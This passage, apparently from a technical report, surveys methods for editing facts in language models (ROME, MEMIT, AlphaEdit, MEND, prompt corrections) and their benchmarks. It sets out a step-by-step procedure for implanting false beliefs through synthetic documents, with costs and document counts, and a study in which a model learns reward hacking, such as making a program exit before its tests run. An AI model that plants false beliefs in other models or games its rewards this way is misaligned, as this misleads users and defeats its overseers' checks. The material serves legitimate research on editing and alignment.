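Some datasets instead require the right answer to be the most probable one. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements for testing edits. Older tests checked specificity, meaning whether an edit leaves other facts unchanged, on randomly chosen facts that an edit is unlikely to affect. On GPT-2 XL, they compared ROME with finetuning one layer on the new statement. The scores are percentages.

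| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Finetuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Finetuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Finetuning without the limit spread the new answer to similar subjects, while finetuning with it often failed on rewordings. ROME largely avoided both problems. Each test made a single edit to a fresh copy of the model.

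The efficacy test is easy to pass, because a model only has to give the new object a higher probability than the old one, such as 2% against 1%. The edited models' writing is more informative than this test. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model described him as a physician in several contexts and did not change another physicist's field. It also credited him with inventing the first vaccine. Fifteen volunteers found ROME's text more consistent with the new facts than text from the limited finetuning, but less fluent.

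As expected from the worked example, ROME also edits a fact in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that changing both "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" and its reverse takes two edits.

### Many facts at once

A company that wants to update its model will rarely have only one correction. Applying ROME 10,000 times in a row to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, left all three CounterFact scores at about 50%. That is what random choice between the two objects would give. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, therefore developed MEMIT, which inserts many facts together. Its change to the matrix is

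Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

K₁ holds the keys of all the edited facts, and R holds the changes needed in their values. C₀ corresponds to C in ROME, scaled by a number that sets how strongly the edit protects old associations.

According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing (2024)*, the main difference between the two methods is that ROME requires the layer to return the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT minimises the error while weighing it against the disturbance to other facts. In the worked example, with C₀ as the identity matrix, the MEMIT formula would move the value returned for (1, 0) from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), halfway to its target.

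MEMIT makes up for this partly by spreading the change over several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. It aims to make a sixth of the required change in layer 3, a fifth of what remains in layer 4, and so on, with layer 8 making the rest. It recomputes the activations after editing each layer, because each edit alters the input to the next layer. With 10,000 CounterFact edits, MEMIT scored 98.9% on efficacy and 88.6% on paraphrases. Specificity fell from 83.5% before editing to 73.7%, so MEMIT disturbed about one in ten of the neighbouring facts it should have left alone.

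AlphaEdit tries to prevent this disturbance by restricting the directions in which the weights can change. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, represent the knowledge to preserve by a matrix K₀ of keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. They then compute a projection matrix P that removes every direction those keys use, so that PK₀ = 0. For any change Δ,

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + ΔPK₀ = WK₀.

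The layer returns the same values for the preserved keys no matter how large the change is. In the worked example, protecting (0.8, 0.6) would completely stop the leak to the similar subject. Protecting (0, 1) as well would make the edit impossible, because the two protected keys span both dimensions.

Real keys use every direction at least a little, so AlphaEdit treats a direction as unused if its eigenvalue is below 0.01. The eigenvalue measures how heavily the keys use that direction. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100.

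| Llama 3 8B | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |

AlphaEdit did far better than MEMIT, but specificity still fell by more than 20 points. The drop is consistent with the proof, which covers only the sampled keys and assumes that the directions treated as unused really are. CounterFact's neighbours may not be in the sample, and their keys resemble those of the edited subjects.

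Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same three scores on Llama 3 8B. Results on newer models were less even. On Llama 3.2 1B, efficacy reached only 91.7%, and specificity fell from 85.1% to 60.0%. They attribute the unevenness to assumptions about how a model arranges its layers. Phi-3, for example, merges matrices that the AlphaEdit code treats as separate. They also found that the protection weakened after about 5,000 edits.

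### A trained editor

*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition), which makes no assumption about where a fact is stored. MEND starts from the gradient, the list of weight changes that finetuning on the correction would make. One step along the raw gradient tends to teach the model only the exact sentence and disturb other answers, so MEND passes the gradient through small neural networks trained to turn it into a better edit.

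A gradient has as many numbers as the matrix it changes, about 100 million for a matrix with 10,000 rows and columns. But for a single token it is the product of a column δ and a row uᵀ, where u is the layer's input and δ measures how the error depends on the layer's output. MEND's networks need to process only those 20,000 numbers. They output a modified pair, δ̃ and ũ, and the edit is

W′ = W − αδ̃ũᵀ,

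where α is a learned step size. This is again a rank-one change, though an answer with several tokens adds up several of them.

To train the networks, Mitchell and colleagues repeatedly apply a practice edit and compute two losses. The first is large if the edited model gives the new answer a low probability on a reworded question, and the second is large if the model's output on an unrelated question has changed. Training minimizes a weighted sum of the two. It takes less than a day on one graphics processor even for models with over 10 billion parameters, and edits are fast afterward. In the MEMIT experiments, MEND processed 10,000 edits in 98 seconds, while MEMIT took over seven hours.

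Its edits were less precise, though. On CounterFact with GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues measured 99.1% efficacy but only 65.4% on paraphrases and 37.9% on specificity. A version adapted to CounterFact raised the paraphrase score to 97.0%, but specificity fell to 5.5%. A trained editor depends on its practice edits, and testing those edits against randomly chosen, unrelated questions does little to teach it to leave closely related facts unchanged.

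### The dispute about location

The ROME paper treated successful editing as evidence for its account of where facts are stored. Averaged over many facts, edits generalised best in the middle layers, which causal tracing had also picked out. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this match holds for individual facts. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, editing a layer should work best for the facts that tracing places there.

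"Does Localization Inform Editing?" traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each one separately at nine layers. It measured an edit's success as the increase in the new object's probability, divided by the largest increase possible. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. Tracing placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT edit, but editing them within those layers still worked.

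Hase and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in success each factor explained. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. The main lesson is that ROME can insert a fact at almost any layer, since its average success was above 96% at every layer they tested except the last. Much of the variation probably comes from failures at the last layer, so the 94.7% figure is less informative about choosing a layer than it seems.

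They also tried edits that should depend more on the original location, such as erasing the true answer or making it more probable. Across all these variants and four editing methods, tracing explained at most 3.2% more of the variation. The match was closest in an artificial task where the model had to produce the right answer from a corrupted subject, as in tracing.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from others, since each layer adds its output to a running total. They don't dismiss tracing, because it pointed to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better than at other tokens. Their experiments covered only short English prompts and two models of at most 6 billion parameters. But if edits work by overriding, the old fact may remain in the unedited layers, so a successful edit is not evidence that the fact was erased.

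Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, accept that tracing an unedited model is a poor guide. They propose examining the model after an edit and comparing successful edits with failed ones. In successful edits to GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, attention in the middle and later layers raised the probability of the new answer, while attention and MLPs together lowered the probability of the old one.

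They used this pattern to design MEGA, which steers the model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. MEGA collects activations from prompts that produce the old and new answers, and learns a transformation from one set to the other. It applies this transformation in the middle and later layers whenever a detector flags a prompt as concerning the edited fact. On 120 CounterFact edits to GPT-2 XL, MEGA and ROME had nearly equal efficacy and specificity, but MEGA scored 93% on paraphrases and ROME 80%. When prompts cast doubt on the new fact, MEGA kept it in every case, whereas ROME scored 36% on one such test and 7% on the other.

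An earlier steering method that acts only on the last layer scored 85% on paraphrases, so choosing the layers by this analysis seems to help. This only partly answers Hase and colleagues, because it concerns where to steer activations, not where to rewrite weights. On edits about well-known entities in Llama 2, MEGA produced the new answer 82% of the time, compared with 99% for ROME. The weights also still contain the old fact, so anyone who has them can recover it by switching off the steering.

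### Scores under realistic tests

Editing a single fact looked like a solved problem, with efficacy near 100%. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested it as a user would, by correcting a model's wrong answers and then asking the same questions again. Their benchmark, QAEdit, has 19,249 questions from three widely used question-answering datasets. They applied each edit to a fresh copy of the model. The table gives the share of edits that worked on Llama 2 7B.

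| Method | Usual scoring | Realistic scoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FT-M (a form of finetuning) | 100.0% | 61.1% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% |
| MEND | 94.2% | 33.3% |
| WISE (extra memory module) | 99.8% | 21.6% |
| GRACE (stored corrections outside the weights) | 98.3% | 1.2% |

The average under realistic scoring was 38.5%. Harder questions explain little of the drop, since success across three models on zsRE, an older editing benchmark, also fell from 95.6% to 43.8% when Yang and colleagues changed only the scoring.

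One cause was a practice called teacher forcing. Suppose the correct answer to "To whom was Grete Stern married?" is "Horacio Coppola". A tester using teacher forcing checks whether the model predicts "Horacio", then supplies "Horacio" whatever the model predicted, and checks whether it continues with "Coppola". A model that would have started with the wrong first name can still get the second part right. The usual scoring gives partial credit for each matching token. It also cuts the answer off at the length of the correct one, so the tester doesn't see what the model would have written next.

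Yang and colleagues removed these advantages in stages, using 3,000 QAEdit questions and Llama 3 8B. Each row below includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Scoring | FT-M | ROME | GRACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual scoring | 100.0% | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| Put a task instruction before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 41.2% |
| Have the model build on its own words | 80.0% | 85.1% | 3.6% |
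| Have another model judge the whole answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 0.3% |
| Let the answer run to a natural stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 0.0% |

For ROME and FT-M, the largest drop came from the last change. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false. One model, asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over, which is a bad answer but shows that the model had acquired the fact. The realistic score therefore combines failures to change the fact with failures to stop after the right answer, and failures to change the fact are less common than 38.5% suggests. GRACE failed differently, because its stored correction mostly stopped working when an instruction preceded the question.

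A second problem is that many benchmarks don't check whether the model was wrong before the edit. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, found that Llama 2 7B already answered 37% to 61% of the questions in three common datasets correctly. Their own benchmark, HalluEditBench, includes only confirmed errors, so efficacy before editing is 0%. To build it, they turned Wikidata facts into questions on 26 topics, kept those that a given model answered wrongly, and sampled about 2,000 for each of three models.

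FT-M, which had scored almost 100% on the older datasets, corrected only about 60% of these errors on Llama 2 and Mistral. MEMIT showed a similar drop. GRACE had the highest efficacy overall, because the efficacy test repeats the exact question used for the edit. It did worse than the unedited model on rewordings, yes-or-no questions and other variants. Of the seven methods, only placing the correction in the prompt improved those answers more than slightly.

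Huang and colleagues also tested side effects more strictly than CounterFact does. For example, after correcting the name of OpenAI's chief scientist, they asked who its chief executive was. On Llama 3 and Mistral, every method except FT-M and the prompt correction left fewer than 40% of such answers unchanged. This kind of damage is the hardest for ROME to avoid, because both questions involve the same key. CounterFact's specificity score doesn't detect it because the score is based on questions about other subjects.

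## Correcting a fact through training documents or the prompt

Developers can also correct a fact without using a formula to rewrite weights. They can put the correction in the prompt, the text given to a model before it answers, which leaves the weights unchanged. Or they can train the model on thousands of documents that treat the correction as common knowledge. A correction in the prompt works immediately but often fails when someone challenges it. Document training takes more resources, but the correction usually withstands challenges better unless it is implausible given what the model has already learned.

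### Corrections in the prompt

In-context editing means stating the new fact in the prompt. If the prompt begins "Anna Berg moved to 4 Quay Street in March", the model can answer questions about her address from that sentence, although its weights still encode Mill Lane. It can also tell a user who lives at 4 Quay Street, since models easily reverse a fact in the prompt. This probably explains much of why the method did well on the reworded questions of Huang and colleagues and why, in tests by Cohen and colleagues, it updated related facts better than the weight edits did.

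A company usually puts such corrections in the system prompt, the instructions that its software adds before every conversation. The model processes all of them, whatever the user asks. A thousand corrections of 50 tokens each would add 50,000 tokens to every conversation. To avoid this, the company can store the corrections outside the model and fetch only the relevant ones. Typically, software converts the question and each stored correction into lists of numbers, finds the corrections whose numbers are most similar to the question's, and adds those to the prompt.

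This search can miss a relevant correction. A question about Anna's address will probably retrieve the right one, but a request to plan deliveries for everyone in her club may not, because it may not mention her name. GRACE, which matches activations instead of text, had a similar weakness when an instruction preceded the question. Withdrawing a claim in the prompt can also make a model discard too much. Park and colleagues' models dropped conclusions that still had other support.

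Where a correction appears also matters. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) put a description of a claim, several paragraphs long, in different parts of a model's conversation. The description had the least effect in the system prompt and the most in pages returned by a web search tool. In user messages, it had more effect the more authority the user claimed. A company might therefore do better to present its corrections as search results. But the same finding shows that later text can easily undo a correction. An unmodified model often accepted a false claim when shown supporting web pages as search results, although it had learned the truth in training.

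Models also abandon prompted facts when told to doubt them. In one test, a model was given a prompt falsely stating that Kansas voters had approved a 2022 amendment removing abortion rights from the state constitution. When told to answer by common sense and from what it actually believed, the model correctly answered that voters had rejected the amendment. A model that had learned something false in training could abandon a true correction in the same way.

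### Synthetic document finetuning, step by step

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) trains a model further on many generated documents that take a claim for granted. Slocum and colleagues based their procedure on an earlier one from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. One of their test claims was that professionals bake cakes at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. Implanting it would take seven steps:

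1. **Universe context.** Write several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences.
2. **Document types.** Have a language model list kinds of text that could mention the claim, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers.
3. **Ideas.** For each type, have it propose specific documents, such as a chapter for apprentice bakers.
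4. **Full documents.** Have it write them. They averaged about 500 tokens.
5. **Revision.** Have a model criticise and rewrite each document to remove contradictions and state the claim more clearly.
6. **Mixing.** Put a short tag before each document and add an equal number of ordinary web pages.
7. **Finetuning.** Train the target model to predict the next token in this mixture, as in pretraining.

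The universe context deals with part of the specification problem. If gravity follows a different law, for example, the writer of the context can decide whether a year on Earth is still the same length. The decision may be arbitrary, but the documents will be consistent about it.

For each claim, Slocum and colleagues trained a model with LoRA on 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages. The synthetic documents came to about 20 million tokens and cost about $80 per claim to generate with Claude Haiku 3.5, or $16 with GPT-4.1 nano, excluding the cost of finetuning. Fewer, longer documents can also work, such as about 9,600 documents of 2,100 tokens each, which give the same total. Training usually needed between 2,000 and 10,000 of the shorter documents to begin instilling a claim.

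Together, the tag and the web pages greatly reduced how often models brought up the claim where it was irrelevant, though they still raised the topic somewhat more often than before training. Without these measures, a model trained on false news about the drug Relyvrio could mention it when asked about a career in healthcare policy. The training computes no loss on the tag, so the model learns to produce the claim after the tag without learning to produce the tag.

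In several experiments that varied the training documents, consistency with the universe context and clear statements of the claim mattered much more than realism. Replacing invented experts and institutions with well-known ones, or removing them, made no difference. One round of revision helped, but a second did not.

The researchers kept the total at 40,000 documents and changed the number of different instructions used to generate them. At one extreme, all 40,000 were paraphrases of the universe context. Variety hardly affected answers to direct questions, but models trained on more varied documents used the claim much more in related reasoning. Allen-Zhu and Li's small models also needed varied biographies before they could answer questions about the people in them.

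### How deeply an implanted claim goes

Slocum and colleagues wanted to know whether a model only repeats an implanted claim or treats it like other knowledge. They call this belief depth, and test it in three ways:

- **Generality:** whether the model uses the claim in tasks that involve it only indirectly.
- **Robustness:** whether the model keeps the claim when someone challenges it or asks the model to examine it.
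- **Internal representation:** whether the model's activations for the claim resemble those for true statements.

They implanted 24 false facts from four classes, mostly one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters.

| Class | Number | Example | Conflict with what the model knows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Contradicts basic science or history |
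| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Sounds plausible, but contradicts technical knowledge |
| Before cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters approved the 2022 amendment | Contradicts reports of a particular event |
| After cutoff | 5 | The US never imposed the tariffs it announced in April 2025 | None, since the event is later than the training data |

The researchers compared SDF with prompting and AlphaEdit. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact and used the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they split the universe context into single-sentence claims, each with a subject, an old object and a new object.

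This was a hard test for AlphaEdit, which was designed for short facts such as the capital of France. Many sentences in a universe context have no simple subject and object. When the researchers shortened these sentences, the model could no longer connect them into one story. When they kept the context, the key at the end of the subject also encoded the words before it, so the edit attached the new value to the wrong thing. Adding more rewordings of each claim did not reliably help. AlphaEdit's poor results don't show that it fails on single triples, but many real corrections involve several.

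The researchers tested generality with three kinds of task. For the cake claim, a model might have to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in a commercial bakery, or make a Fermi estimate (a rough calculation built from several guesses) of what bakeries spend on oven maintenance. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each answer fitted the false or the true version of the claim, and the researchers excluded ambiguous answers.

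Prompting and SDF both did well except on egregious facts, while AlphaEdit did poorly. One false claim was that traders unconsciously favour prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. When asked whether finance students should take psychology courses, the prompted and SDF models both recommended them and cited the invented research. The AlphaEdit model gave a balanced answer that did not mention the research. SDF models trained only on English documents gave the false answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English.

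**Robustness.** When challenged, SDF models kept most claims that were not egregious, while prompted models often dropped theirs. The researchers told each model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text containing the claim, and had Claude argue against the claim over four turns. In the debate about Kansas, the SDF model defended its false result by citing high rural turnout, a detail from the universe context.

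The researchers implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and varied the length of its reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens. None of their methods for extending the reasoning consistently weakened the false beliefs. In every group of facts, the model switched between the false and true claims partway through its reasoning at most 10% of the time.

To test whether the SDF models were only pretending to believe the claims, the researchers told an unmodified model to pretend that the false facts were true, then placed it and the SDF models in situations where a false answer would cause real harm. The pretending model often gave up the subtle and before-cutoff claims, but the SDF models mostly kept them. This is good evidence that the SDF models were not simply role-playing. It also means that a model given a mistaken correction through SDF may keep acting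 on it when the mistake is dangerous.

**Internal representation.** The researchers trained a linear probe on 200 ordinary questions to distinguish true statements from false ones, then applied it to the implanted claims. After prompting or SDF, the probe usually classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false, except for the most egregious false claims. A prompt can therefore change a model's activations as well as its answers. However, additional instructions telling the models to doubt themselves weakened the effect of the prompt more than that of SDF.

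They then tried a harder test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts, added 20 facts they had not implanted, and trained probes to separate true from false across all of them, testing each probe on a fact left out of its training. The probes detected most of the false facts but failed on all five after-cutoff facts and three of the five before-cutoff facts, which suggests that the model represented those eight much like genuine knowledge.

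A successful probe does not prove that the model disbelieves a claim. One such probe appeared to respond to hypothetical scenarios, but also to how ordinary or surprising a statement was. The synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" much more often than normal web text, so the probe may have partly detected the documents' style.

The results also seem to extend beyond one model. In a comparison of models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the implanted claims held at least as firmly in larger models as in smaller ones. But the researchers had developed their procedure on Llama, and some other models scored about 20% lower on two of the tests.

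### Why implausible claims are harder to implant

The best predictor of success was the probability the model assigned to the false answer on multiple-choice questions before training. On most of the tests, this probability explained about 60% of the variation in success between facts. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility predicted success much less well.

Egregious claims also needed a larger number of different documents. With the amount of training held constant, cutting that number from 40,000 to 2,000 only slightly reduced belief in the more plausible claims. For one egregious claim, about comments in computer code, the same cut reduced belief, as measured by answers to open questions, from 80% to 50%.

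A likely reason is that basic knowledge is connected to much else that a model has learned. A model has seen the inverse-square law of gravity in textbooks, worked problems and accounts of planetary orbits, and SDF changes only some of what it learned from them. The model trained on the inverse-cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. By contrast, a model has learned little else that would conflict with a false result for one vote.

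In this account, how hard a correction is depends on the model's confidence in the old answer, not on whether that answer is true. Real corrections should usually be easier than these experiments, because other facts the model has learned will support a true claim. But if a falsehood is so common that the model treats it as basic knowledge, the model may respond to the correction as it would to an egregious falsehood. Someone planning a correction can check for this in advance, with little compute, by measuring the probability that the model assigns to the right answer.

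### Documents labelled as false

If a model is trained on documents that debunk a falsehood in order to correct it, the model may learn the falsehood from them, because they have to repeat it.

Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every synthetic document stating that the document was false and meant to mislead a model. A longer version also listed the false details. Both notices weakened belief in egregious claims but had almost no effect on belief in the others. When asked whether such a document was trustworthy, the models easily recognised the notice and said no, yet training on the documents still taught them the claims.

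In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) measured the same effect, known as negation neglect, on Qwen3-8B. One set of documents claimed that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, with strongly worded labels before and after each text stating that none of it had happened. Across four test sets, models trained on labelled documents called the claims fictional in only 0% to 22% of their answers. Models trained without the labels did so in 1% to 30%, so the labels had practically no effect.

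Penman suggests that the labels may be too small a part of each document. Next-token training rewards the model for predicting every word, and most of the words describe Sheeran's victory. The model has to know the story to predict those words well, but learning that the story is false helps it mainly with the words of the label.

Penman's solution, Goggles, changes the training by using small networks to alter the gradient, as the editor MEND does. To train these networks, Penman had a copy of the model answer questions about some 4,000 invented subjects, with a prompt explaining that the material was fictional. The networks learned to alter the gradients so that a second copy, finetuned on the documents without that explanation, would give similar answers. Penman then used the trained networks while finetuning on new, unlabelled documents. The resulting models described the claims as fictional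 in 76% to 94% of their answers, and still did so after hundreds of training steps.

This is close to the ideal result for a falsehood, since the model recognises the rumour and rejects it. But preparing the networks took about 190 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors, and they work only with one model and one LoRA setup. In-context distillation, which Penman used as a baseline, is simpler for a single falsehood. It has a prompted copy of the model answer questions about the subject, then trains the model to give the same answers without the prompt. It scored 95% and 100% on the two sets where Penman tried it. It needs new questions and answers for every subject, but this hardly matters when there is only one falsehood to correct.

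Neither study tested an ordinary debunking article, which argues against a claim throughout instead of telling the false story between two warnings. Such an article may well do less harm, but documents that take the truth for granted are safer for SDF. If Anna never lived in Mill Lane, most of the documents should mention her real address. The rumour can appear in sample conversations where a user repeats it and the model corrects it, so that the model learns to produce the correction and not the rumour.

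### Beliefs that do not survive a different test

The three tests of belief depth examine a model after SDF, but developers often train the model further. A belief that passes the tests may not affect this later training as expected. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports such a case, though it involves an attitude instead of a plain fact.

The experiment used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes rewarded responses more likely. A model can sometimes earn the reward without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before the tests run. This is called reward hacking, and models that learn it can start behaving badly in unrelated situations. A known remedy is to state in the training prompts that reward hacking is acceptable, so that the model doesn't learn it as misconduct.

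Jose and Stastny tried to implant this message beforehand with SDF. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The documents totaled 200 million tokens, ten times as many as Slocum and colleagues used. After training, the model approved of reward hacking more on every test, including debates and judgments of its own hacks.

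The model then learned to hack during reinforcement learning, and the implanted belief gave no protection. On a combined measure of bad behaviour, the four SDF runs in which models learned to hack scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for runs without SDF or the prompt. With the message in the prompt, scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to hack. The message therefore worked only in the prompt, and training on documents containing it seems to have made the behaviour worse.

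In a second experiment, about 19,000 documents stated that reward hackers prefer to judge actions by their consequences, an association the original model did not have. After SDF and the same reinforcement learning, the model did give more consequentialist answers. Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF can add a new association but does not easily override an old one, even when the model's answers suggest that it has.

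The evidence comes from one model and one set of coding tasks, and reward hacking may have unusually strong links to other bad behaviour. Nobody has run the same test on a correction to an ordinary fact. But most corrections replace something the model has already learned, so a developer who keeps training a corrected model should repeat the tests afterwards.

### Training a model to believe its prompt

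SDF needs a new set of documents and a new finetuning run for each claim or group of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to replace these repeated runs with a single one. Prompt-conditioned SDF, their method, trains one model on documents about many false facts, with the relevant fact in a marked part of the prompt before each document. Users can then put a new fact in the same place, and the model should treat it as its own knowledge.

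They generated about 10,000 false facts on subjects from astronomy to video games, and trained Qwen3-8B on different numbers of them, using 100 documents per fact. They added some true facts so that the model wouldn't learn to treat everything in the marked place as false, and ordinary questions to teach it to ignore irrelevant facts. They counted a response as showing belief only if it agreed with the fact and neither the response nor the model's reasoning named the prompt as the source.

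On simple questions about facts the model had not trained on, the belief rate rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 with 100 training facts and 0.86 with 10,000. Each tenfold increase between 100 and 10,000 facts added about 0.1. The largest run would have needed about a million documents. Rates were lower for false facts from two public datasets, so the result depends partly on the test and training facts having come from the same generator.

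The original model started at only 0.09, even though it often followed the fact in the prompt, because it added that the information came from there. This is usually harmless for a correction. A customer who asks for Anna's address still gets the correct one if the assistant explains that it is using an updated record. The low starting score matters mainly to the safety researchers for whom Sutradhar and Roger designed the method, who want to observe how a model behaves when it actually believes something false.

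The new beliefs were also easier to overturn than those from SDF on a single fact. In one test, a user asked the model whether it was sure, then told it that authoritative references contradicted its answer. The prompt-conditioned model did better than the original model but gave in more often than the SDF models. It was weakest on egregious facts and events after its training cutoff. About those events, it had no knowledge of its own and tended to name the prompt as its source.

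The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward answers that followed the fact without mentioning the prompt. This method matched ordinary SDF on some tests, but its belief rate is harder to trust because the model may only have learned to leave out the source. The researchers also translated activations from the middle layers into words. When the original model processed a false fact, the translations often included words such as "false" and "wrong". In the trained model, these words were about as rare for false facts as for true ones, both before and after the reinforcement learning. This supports the claim that the model had stopped treating the facts as false, at least in a way this tool can detect.

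Prompt-conditioned SDF also preserved most of the model's ability to tell real things from invented ones, which training on a single false fact had damaged. For ordinary corrections, though, the method has the same weakness as prompting, because the model goes back to its old answer in any conversation that doesn't include the fact.

### Comparing the three approaches

Prompting, direct rewriting and SDF differ in the resources and access they require, how deeply they change the model and how easily someone can reverse them.

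| | Prompt | Direct rewriting | SDF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Cost** | No training, but extra tokens in every conversation or a search for each question | Usually seconds per edit, after some preparation for each model | About $16 to $80 to generate documents for one claim, plus finetuning |
| **Depth** | The model uses the fact in related tasks but often drops it under challenge | Often works on direct questions but seldom in related tasks | The model uses plausible claims in related tasks and keeps them under challenge |
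| **Reversibility** | Delete the correction | Restore a saved copy of the weights | Remove the LoRA addition or restore a saved copy |
| **Access needed** | The prompt, or the software that builds it | The weights | The weights or a finetuning service |

SDF can be done through a finetuning service because the training texts can be written as conversations. Slocum and colleagues implanted claims this way in GPT-4.1, whose weights OpenAI does not release, and found that the method worked especially well there. Direct rewriting is impossible without the weights. Reversing SDF also requires control of the model, since argument seldom changed the model's answers in the tests. SDF is therefore a poor choice for facts that change every month, such as prices or the holders of an office, for which the prompt is cheaper and easier to update.

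Combining two methods does not reliably work better than using one. When Slocum and colleagues gave SDF models a system prompt repeating the implanted claim, belief rose slightly for subtle and before-cutoff facts but fell considerably for egregious ones. None of the three methods guarantees erasure. A prompt does not change the weights, and the model that used the inverse-cube law could still recognise it as false.

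## Checking whether the consequences of a fact change with it

If a model is edited to answer that Ana's mother is Cleo, a pilot with a son named Felix, it should also answer that Ana's mother is a pilot and that Felix is Ana's half-brother. Propagation tests check these dependent answers after an edit. Methods that rewrite weights have mostly done badly on these tests because they usually change the answer to the direct question but only some of the answers that depend on it.

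### How a propagation test works

The tester starts from the specification, turns each triple that should change into a question, and compares the edited model's answers with the expected ones. Two conditions have to hold before an answer counts:

- **The edit worked.** If the model still names Bea as Ana's mother, a question about her mother's profession only measures the same failure again.
- **The model had the other facts it needs.** If it never learned that Cleo is a pilot, it can't say that Ana's mother is one, however well the edit spread.

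A wrong answer that meets both conditions suggests that the edit failed to propagate. The resulting score covers only cases that meet those conditions. Suppose an edit works 60% of the time and, when it does, the model gets half of the consequences right. The propagation score is 50%, but a user who asks about a consequence will get the right answer only about 30% of the time.

The conditions also mean that different models are tested on different questions, so small differences between their scores mean little. In tests by Cohen and colleagues, only 29% of the questions about recent facts remained for GPT-2, while 94% of those about popular subjects remained for GPT-3.

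The type of wrong answer also helps show what the edit did. If the model still gives the old answer, that suggests the edit didn't affect the consequence. An answer of "unknown" or a new wrong answer shows that the edit changed something, but not correctly.

### RippleEdits

RippleEdits, the benchmark behind the six criteria described earlier, was the first broad test of this kind. Cohen and colleagues took its edits from three sources:

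- **Recent:** 2,000 facts that had changed in Wikidata after July 2022, which imitate the update of an outdated model.
- **Random:** 1,000 false edits to subjects ranging from obscure to famous, such as moving the capital of France to London.
- **Popular:** 1,000 false edits to subjects with heavily read Wikipedia pages.

Each edit comes with about 19 to 27 questions on average. The researchers tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND on GPT-2 XL, and some of these methods on GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and LLaMA, which have 6 to 20 billion parameters. GPT-3's weights are not public, so they could only test putting the correction in its prompt.

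The weight-editing methods averaged between 38% and 66%. Even these averages overstate the methods' performance, because they include criteria that need no inference. The scores below are for MEMIT on GPT-2 XL with popular subjects.

| Criterion | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Logical generalization | 6.7% |
| Compositionality I | 45.2% |
| Compositionality II | 21.2% |
| Subject aliasing | 100% |
| Preservation | 100% |
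| Relation specificity | 24.3% |
| Average | 49.6% |

The perfect preservation score is also unreliable. It is based on an average of about one preservation question for every two edits, and the same method scored 20% with random subjects.

Logical generalization was especially hard with popular subjects. ROME's accuracy on GPT-J fell from 53.8% with random subjects to 5.5% with popular ones. A likely reason is that the model has learned more facts about popular subjects, so more facts have to change.

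Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", scored higher than ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 on LLaMA. GPT-3 averaged between 78% and 90% with this method, but only 31% on logical generalization with popular subjects. In a sample of its responses to those questions, it declined to answer 49% of the time.

The researchers also examined 200 wrong answers for each of six combinations of model and method, and at least 68% were abstentions or new errors. For example, LLaMA edited with ROME gave the old answer in 20.5% of the failures, abstained in 45%, and gave a different wrong or unrelated answer in 34.5%. An abstention is much better than the old claim when the goal is to retract a falsehood, but it is still a failure when the goal is to update a fact such as an address.

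### Scores on newer models

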